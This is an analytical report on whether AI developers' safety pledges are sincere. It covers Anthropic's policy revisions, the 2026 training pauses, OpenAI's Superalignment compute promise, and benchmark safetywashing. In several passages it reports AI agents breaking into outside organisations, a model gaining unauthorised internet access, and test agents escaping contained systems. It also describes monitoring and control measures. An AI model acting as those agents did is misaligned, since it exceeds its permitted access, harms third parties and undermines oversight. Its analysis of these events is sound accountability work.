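| What it must do | Pause training | Delay development and deployment as needed |
| When it may resume | The security is in place and sufficient | If it leads: it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or it no longer has a significant lead. If competitors have strong safeguards: it has matched them |
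| Whether competitors matter | Only through the footnote | In every case |
| Evidence it needs about competitors | None, unless it uses the footnote | "Clear" or "strong" evidence |

Suppose Anthropic and one competitor are each a month from finishing a highly capable model, and neither can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. The old approach pointed towards stopping, unless Anthropic used the footnote. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitor lacks strong safeguards. It must still publish a risk report explaining why it continued. If that explanation relies heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of the company's directors.

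The remaining commitments to delay may also be hard to apply. Anthropic warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether the circumstances that would trigger them had arisen.

Later versions softened the change slightly. Anthropic (2026) explained in its record of the policy's revisions that version 3.1 made clear it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in July 2026, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix did not require it, though outsiders could not show that it had failed to do so.

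### Why Anthropic says it changed the policy

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in announcing version 3.0 was that its danger thresholds had turned out to be much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they posed little risk, but passing didn't prove the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

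Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

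These reasons rest on the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *TIME* in a remark quoted by Semafor that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

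Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but rejected this because doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose. Outsiders would have been less likely to notice a quiet redefinition, so Anthropic's decision to change the structure openly is some evidence of candour.

A pause at one company prevents accidents with that company's models, even if no other company joins. In 2026, developers' own models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and such accidents are just as harmful when a rival is reckless. The argument from competition, which is strongest if a pause achieves nothing unless others join, works better for dangers that arise whoever builds the technology first.

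### The critics' reading, and what each reading predicts

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but not to let it interfere much with its business plans.

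A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only if others accepted equivalent policies, it could have said so from the start. The commenter thought the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional. That is not quite right, because the footnote about competitors made an exception, but few people would have found it or guessed that it would become the main rule. Outside LessWrong, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, also described the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

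According to Semafor, one of Anthropic's board members defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. A pause commitment is likewise meant to hold when the company wants to break it, so critics could reasonably take the board member's phrase as a description of what Anthropic had lost.

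The timing of the change partly supports both sides. Anthropic changed the policy before it had to pause, so it did not literally break its promise. But two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risks rather than pause, though its models were moving towards the levels at which a pause might become necessary.

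Anthropic had also shown earlier signs of loosening its rules. In October 2024 it admitted finishing one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard by excluding more kinds of insider threat. Anthropic disclosed both changes, and both were small. A critic would say that the company tends to adjust a rule when the rule starts to constrain it.

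If Anthropic's explanation is right, the company will likely still accept substantial delays when they would make its own models safer. It will also likely publish uncomfortable risk reports and push for laws that bind its competitors as well as itself. If the critics are right, its delays will likely be short, mostly follow incidents that left it little choice, and not make it miss an important launch. It will also likely weaken its new goals when they become difficult to meet.

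So far Anthropic's record on the new goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, is fairly good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards, and Anthropic compared the system's results with those of outside researchers it paid to do the same work. In February the company had said it was only moderately confident of success. But Anthropic grades these goals itself, and building a better testing system doesn't require it to delay a product.

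### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers retreated as well as Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a mid-2026 assessment by seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers were already worried about advanced AI, so their harshness is unsurprising, but anyone can check whether the wording changed by reading the policies.

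Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "Critical" capability until it specifies safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI sets the standards for those safeguards, so it also decides when the halt ends. The same edition added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a competitor's release.

Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 edition, it added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Meta wrote more bluntly in its February 2025 framework that it would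 stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their promises depend partly on competitors about a year before Anthropic made that condition central to its policy. Anthropic can cite this as evidence that the competitive pressure is real. Critics can reply that a developer that makes its caution depend on its rivals gives them a reason to do the same, so each company that weakens its promise makes it easier for the next to follow. If every developer waits for the others, none has to pause, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

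### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some work in 2026, but mostly not because a published condition required it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The pauses began soon afterwards.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | What the company gave up | Who could verify it |
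|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in; signs that its Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Research time and computing power | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Followed the disclosure of three break-ins | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Research time | Mainly Anthropic |
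| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Research time; a "real competitive cost", by its own account | Mainly OpenAI; outsiders could check one software flaw it found |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | One model's release | No end date announced with the halt | Sales of that model | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but not the test results |
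| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to its chief executive | First stage of training its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training | Time and some sales | The public for releases; evaluators inside the company, potentially, for training |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August pause. OpenAI also stopped running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and later restored more restricted access. Many projects stayed on hold until staff could move them to safer systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

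OpenAI also adopted a small standing rule for pausing work. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by an estimated 20%. The 30-minute limit makes this promise more precise than most in the companies' published frameworks, though outsiders can't see the alarms.

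In September OpenAI used its pause to test how well its models were contained. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that teams of agents tried to break out of restricted research systems. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. One weakness was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose maintainers later published a record of the flaw, confirming that the testing had found a real problem.

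Outsiders could confirm much less about the repairs. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two non-profits had not verified the fixes by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

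Anthropic described its own suspensions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 2026 post. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, saying it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

### What an insincere developer would have done

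OpenAI gave something up by pausing after a break-in, but a company that cared only about money might well have done the same. OpenAI could not let its software keep attacking other companies. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered harm might sue. It also had customers and regulators to reassure. Suppose 90% of sincere developers and 70% of insincere ones would pause after such an incident (these figures are also invented). If we had thought OpenAI 50% likely to be sincere, the pause would raise that to only 56%.

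After the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold to gather more evidence that its models were aligned. This decision is a little more informative because it went beyond repairing the systems that had failed. However, the extra delay was short, since OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had also determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical capability in cyberattacks. Its framework called for a halt to any model confirmed at that level until suitable safeguards existed, so the pause may have partly fulfilled an existing promise.

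The September pause was wider. OpenAI imposed it without knowing whether its competitors were following similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is weak evidence against the view that a leading developer cannot realistically stop alone, because the pause lasted only 11 days, while Anthropic worries about a pause lasting until a hard research problem is solved. OpenAI has published no estimate of the "real competitive cost", so outsiders cannot compare it with the harm another break-in would do.

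Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of sincerity than either training pause, because OpenAI gave up a launch over what its own researchers had found. Still, an insincere company might also have withheld the model and kept selling the previous one, since many business customers would refuse to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could be partly blamed for what the agent did. The evidence would be stronger if customers had wanted GPT-6.1 Astra despite its behaviour and OpenAI had refused to sell it to them.

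Anthropic's August suspensions are the hardest to interpret. They covered the kinds of work most likely to lead to another break-in, so caution about lawsuits explains them nearly as well as concern for safety does.

### The releases that continued

Developers kept releasing models throughout this period. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after its post about suspended work (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, 2026). OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), less than a week after restarting its largest training run. On 22 September, two days into OpenAI's wider pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

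These releases don't contradict the training pauses. A developer finishes most of a model's training before it sells the model, so it can pause training and keep its current income. A pause would show up later, as a longer gap between releases. But Daily Sabah had reported that each company was releasing new models every four to six weeks. At that rate, a pause of 11 days or two weeks could go unnoticed, though a six-week delay would be much harder to hide.

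### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident had caused the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

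Of the year's pauses, this one is the best evidence of sincerity, because the most obvious alternative explanation doesn't apply to it. Anthropic also announced it when the text of its policy gave the company wide discretion to continue. A company that had rewritten its policy only to avoid delays would have had little reason to pause.

But the announcement may have cost Anthropic less than the delay suggests. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. With Anthropic worth around $1.3 trillion, that rise added well over $100 billion to its value on paper. If investors were rewarding caution, even an insincere company would have had a strong financial reason to announce a delay.

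The rise may have had other causes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. If true, they might explain both the investors' enthusiasm and an urgent interest in security. Anthropic was also under pressure from its own side. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months.

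Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly. The article added that the company had kept updating its best existing models in recent months. Outsiders can't tell from this report how much income Anthropic lost.

Anthropic still asks more of the industry than it promises to do alone. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait. The gap fits the company's argument that it is limited in what it can do without its competitors, though critics could equally see it as a sign of how little Anthropic will accept voluntarily.

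Two new promises to stop appeared on the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed it possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commits Anthropic to a much larger sacrifice than a six-week delay, but only if the company's own beliefs change. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained why he thought Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely. A company whose business depends on continuing might be the last to reach that conclusion, even if everyone in it is honest.

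OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it. OpenAI suggested that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and said it would publish its own progress on that measure. If OpenAI commits to a numerical threshold and lets someone else confirm the score, outsiders will be able to tell when it has to stop.

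Anthropic's delay has no such number, because it reportedly ends when the company is satisfied with its own progress. But training is due to start in January 2027, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the middle of that month. If the safety work is unfinished when training is due to start, Anthropic will have to choose between extending the delay and starting anyway.

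## Whether safety work gets resources and improves safety

Anthropic's delay will make its next model safer only if enough people and computers are working on safety in the meantime and their work reduces the danger. The same is true of safety work at any developer. A company can announce a research programme and then give it too few resources. It can also spend generously on research that it calls safety work but that mainly improves its products.

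### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

The best-known promise about safety spending concerned compute, the industry's word for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to steer such a system, and set itself the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that this system was trustworthy, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

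OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Leike called that "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Keeping the promise looked like a sacrifice, because compute used for alignment can't also train the next product. But the same announcement advertised jobs on the team, so the promise could have helped a company recruit even if it didn't intend to keep it.

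Unlike most safety claims, this one contained a number, but the number was hard to interpret. The promise covered only compute "secured to date", meaning by July 2023, so OpenAI owed nothing extra as it bought more chips. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. One of his sources mentioned three possible readings. To compare them, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023 (an invented figure).

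| Reading | Units in each of years 1 to 3 | Units in year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | 20 |

If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800, it would have 1,500 units over the four years. Twenty units would be just over 1% of that, and even 80 units would be about 5%.

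OpenAI also promised the compute for work on aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team itself, and expected many teams to contribute. It didn't name anyone who would check whether it kept the promise.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, after both leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups.

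Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. Nearly every research team wants more chips than it gets, so a refused request is weak evidence. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI could have rebutted the story with a single figure, but it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the dispute over Altman can't fully explain it.

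Two years later, according to Tech Brew, a *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. If the 1% to 2% refers to the compute secured by July 2023, it fits the reading in which OpenAI provides most of the compute in the last year. That reading makes some sense, because OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher before using much compute to run it. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could still keep the promise through other teams.

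However, a company that was saving compute for a team's later work would be unlikely to disband the team within its first year. OpenAI probably gave the work much less priority than its announcement implied, even if the announcement was worded too loosely for anyone to prove a breach.

OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research organisation. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended doing more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Holmes acknowledged in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put enough weight on safety. Still, safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate team could. But once they are spread across the company, there is no safety team whose budget outsiders can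 ask about.

### What OpenAI has spent since

OpenAI's later figure of 20% instead measures the extra compute needed to monitor its most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported it as the company's own estimate. The percentage is relative to the compute those models use, not to all of OpenAI's compute, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. If those models used a third of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would need extra compute equal to about 7% of the total.

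The monitoring looks for attempts to gain unauthorised access, steal data, cause damage or get around safeguards. It takes more resources as OpenAI runs these models more, whereas in 2023 OpenAI promised a fixed amount. But it guards against misbehaviour by today's models, while the Superalignment team was supposed to find out how to control far more capable ones.

In November 2026, OpenAI also began a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

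Much larger sums come from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", with no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion within a year. That is under 1% of the roughly $130 billion its stake in the company was then worth, but more than a hundred times the $7.6 million it gave away in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists two safety grants from 2024, $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. Together they were about a quarter of that year's total.

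It is unclear how much of the $1 billion will go to preventing AI catastrophes. The money also has to cover medical research, jobs and community programmes. "Resilience" includes making models safer, protecting young users, and preparing for both natural and AI-enabled biological threats. The grants may do a lot of good, but they are weaker evidence of the company's sincerity than compute for safety work would be, because they don't take chips away from its products.

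| Figure | Who supplied it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% over four years (July 2023) | OpenAI | A promise, based on compute secured by that date |
| About 1% to 2% | The *New Yorker*, as reported by Tech Brew | Compute that the Superalignment team received |
| About 25 people (May 2024) | Kahn | The Superalignment team when it ended, not all of OpenAI's safety staff |
| About 20% (August 2026) | OpenAI | Extra compute for monitoring, relative to what the monitored models use |
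| At least $1 billion (March 2026) | OpenAI Foundation | Planned grants for all its causes |

Each figure is a share of a different total, so adding them would not give the share of OpenAI's resources that goes to safety. Comparing companies would be even harder unless they all counted the same things.

### Which safety research companies publish

Outsiders can count published papers without a company's help. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a server where researchers post papers before formal publication. They kept the 80 papers about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, and put each into a single category.

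They also considered whether a company that cared nothing for safety would still have reasons to do each kind of research, such as improving its reputation, complying with regulation, or making its products more useful.

| Research topic | Papers | Commercial incentive, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Using human feedback better in training | 31 | Strong: it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
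| Interpretability (working out what a model's internal numbers mean) | 19 | Indirect: it attracts skilled staff and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Strong: customers can use the model where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: they help satisfy regulators and support claims of safety |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design and unlearning dangerous knowledge | 10 | Mixed: honest models are more useful, but limits on power-seeking may make AI agents less capable |
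| Model organisms (small models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Weak: the results could lead to regulation or legal liability |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 | Mixed: cooperation is useful, but nobody may know whom to blame for a failure |
| Control (keeping a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad) | 0 | Weak: it implies that the company's models may have such goals |

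Human feedback and interpretability accounted for 50 of the 80 papers. A company would pay for research on human feedback even if it cared only about sales, so this research is very weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's work on model organisms is better evidence because it could help regulators or a plaintiff's lawyer. Safety evaluations are useful, but Delaney and colleagues warn that companies designing their own tests may make them too easy.

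The count has serious limits. It leaves out unpublished work, some of which a company may have good reason to keep private, since a paper on resisting attacks can help attackers. It also treats a short paper the same as a year's work by a large team. It missed some relevant DeepMind research on interacting systems, partly because the titles lacked the right search terms. Delaney and colleagues also didn't count the companies' other papers, so their figures don't show what share of each company's research concerned safety.

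The figures are also more than two years old, and incentives have changed since. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on control if outside researchers showed it was promising. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which is a form of control, after the Hugging Face break-in gave it a strong commercial reason to do so.

### Separating safety from capability

A paper can be about safety without making any model safer. Researchers often measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether better results on safety benchmarks reflect safer models or just more capable ones. They took their title from the existing word for overstating a contribution to safety. Their main method has four steps:

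1. Collect a set of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ren and colleagues used 12 such tests and 26 chat models.
2. Standardise the results, so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differ most. A model's total on this combination is its capabilities score. For the chat models, this single score captured 70.8% of the variation in results.
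4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the rankings agree. This measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

This example uses five invented models, two capability tests and three safety tests. A higher score on any safety test means a safer result.

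| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Pleasing answers | Resistance to trick requests | Lack of weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −1.5 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 20 | −1.0 | 58 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 40 | −0.5 | 55 | 45 | 74 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 1.0 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.0 | 82 | 70 | 40 |
| **Correlation with capabilities** | | | | **0.9** | **−0.1** | **−0.9** |

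When two capability tests broadly agree, the first principal component weights them equally, so a model's capabilities score is the sum of its two standardised results divided by √2. Both tests have a standard deviation of about 14.1. Model A is 20 points below average on knowledge and 10 below on maths, so its standardised results are −1.41 and −0.71. These sum to −2.12, and dividing by √2 gives a capabilities score of −1.5.

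For pleasing answers, the ranking matches the capabilities ranking except that B and C have changed places. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*<sup>2</sup>) / (*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

A developer that replaced model D with model E could announce that its score for pleasing answers had risen from 70 to 82, which is about the improvement anyone would expect from a more capable model. The developer could leave out that model E did worse on the weapons test because it knows more about weapons.

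### What Ren and colleagues found

Ren and colleagues express correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a model does well to score highly | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (researchers use it to study how people can supervise AI) | 88.8% |
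| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests that use tricks to get past its training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
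| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that would help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. MT-Bench scores had a 79.8% correlation with the compute used in training, so a developer could expect a better result just from training a bigger model. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

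How a benchmark calculates its score can matter as much as what it tests. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose one model states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right, while another states 90% confidence and gets 80% right. The Brier score adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and a lower score is better. The calibrated model gets 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The overconfident one gets a better score, 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.17, because its higher accuracy outweighs its overconfidence.

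Across the chat models, Brier score results had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy. A developer that wanted to look good could therefore report the Brier score and claim better calibration when its new model was only more accurate.

A company can present capability gains as safety progress without intending to mislead anyone. Google DeepMind reported results on one part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, though they also think companies report such results to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. They observe that people tend to classify whatever a safety team publishes as safety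 research. If so, the size of a company's safety team may overstate how much of its work is about safety.

### Objections to the method

Scores on a benchmark can rise with capability and the benchmark can still measure something important. A model that repeats fewer false beliefs does less harm to people who trust it, even if it improved only because it got bigger. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve truthfulness, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't solve. This is sensible if the trend continues, but the dangers people fear most may appear only in models more capable than any that Ren and colleagues tested.

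The correlations also don't show what caused the improvement. Developers that can afford the most compute may also do the most safety training, which would then explain some of the improvement. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chatbots. The correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

A low correlation with capability also doesn't establish a benchmark's quality, as Ren and colleagues state. A test that graded models by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero, but it would measure nothing. Someone still has to argue that a benchmark measures a real danger.

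Ren and colleagues sometimes conclude more than their correlations support. They describe much of the work on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems that they can't fully understand, as repackaged capability research, partly because scores on QuALITY and another dataset common in this work correlate closely with capability. But a researcher can use such a dataset to compare two ways of supervising the same model, and then a difference in capability can't explain the result. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to drop this precaution once a benchmark becomes popular.

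The disagreement matters for judging OpenAI's 2023 promise because scalable oversight was central to the Superalignment plan. If Ren and colleagues are right, some of the promised compute might have gone into making better products even if OpenAI had delivered all of it.

The percentages may also be out of date. The chat models that Ren and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier and include Meta's Llama 3. Developers may since have trained their models specifically against flattery or jailbreaks, which could have changed the correlations. Ren and colleagues found signs of an earlier change like this in a set of deliberately difficult language questions, which may once have measured something distinct but by 2024 mostly measured general capability. They recommend rechecking the correlations whenever training methods change.

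A developer can largely avoid these problems by testing the same model with and without a safety measure. OpenAI could run the same agents on the same tasks in a sealed test environment, with its monitoring on and then off, and publish how many unauthorised actions succeeded each time. The estimate that monitoring takes 20% extra compute doesn't show how many break-ins the monitoring would prevent.

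## What developers do when laws are proposed

OpenAI decided for itself how much monitoring to run and how much to publish about it. When legislators propose to make safety work compulsory, a developer must support the proposal, oppose it or stay silent, and it often explains its choice in a signed letter. That choice is the most direct test of the charge that developers talk about safety to prevent regulation. If the charge is true, we would expect developers to oppose laws that would bind them, especially when those laws look likely to pass.

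### How to compare words with lobbying

The comparison has five steps:

1. Take one bill and list what each version would make the developer do.
2. Find what the developer was saying publicly about regulation in the same months.
3. Collect its letters to legislators, the amendments it proposed and any official records of its meetings.
4. Trace the money, including donations by executives and spending by trade associations.
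5. Compare the final text with each request, and check who else asked for the same change.

Letters are usually the most useful of these sources. US federal lobbying reports give a company's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but the company doesn't have to say which side it took.

A developer's opposition to a safety bill proves little by itself, because some safety bills are bad. Such opposition has at least three possible explanations, and each predicts different behaviour.

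| What to look at | The developer wants to avoid regulation | It wants to burden rivals | It honestly disagrees with the bill's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | To any duty that would bind it | To exemptions for smaller companies | To particular flaws, which critics with nothing at stake also see |
| Amendments | Remove duties and put little in their place | Add fixed costs that it can already afford | Replace a duty with one that could work as well |
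| Response when legislators meet its requests | Finds new objections | Supports the bill | Supports the bill, or at least stops opposing it |
| Preferred level of government | Whichever is least likely to act | Whichever can reach its rivals | The same one, even when that level is about to act |

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In 2022 legislators were debating whether to classify general-purpose systems, which customers can adapt to many tasks, as high-risk. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents released under freedom of information rules to show how OpenAI argued against this classification. Its staff met European Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent officials a seven-page paper in September.

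| OpenAI's request | The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 |
|---|---|
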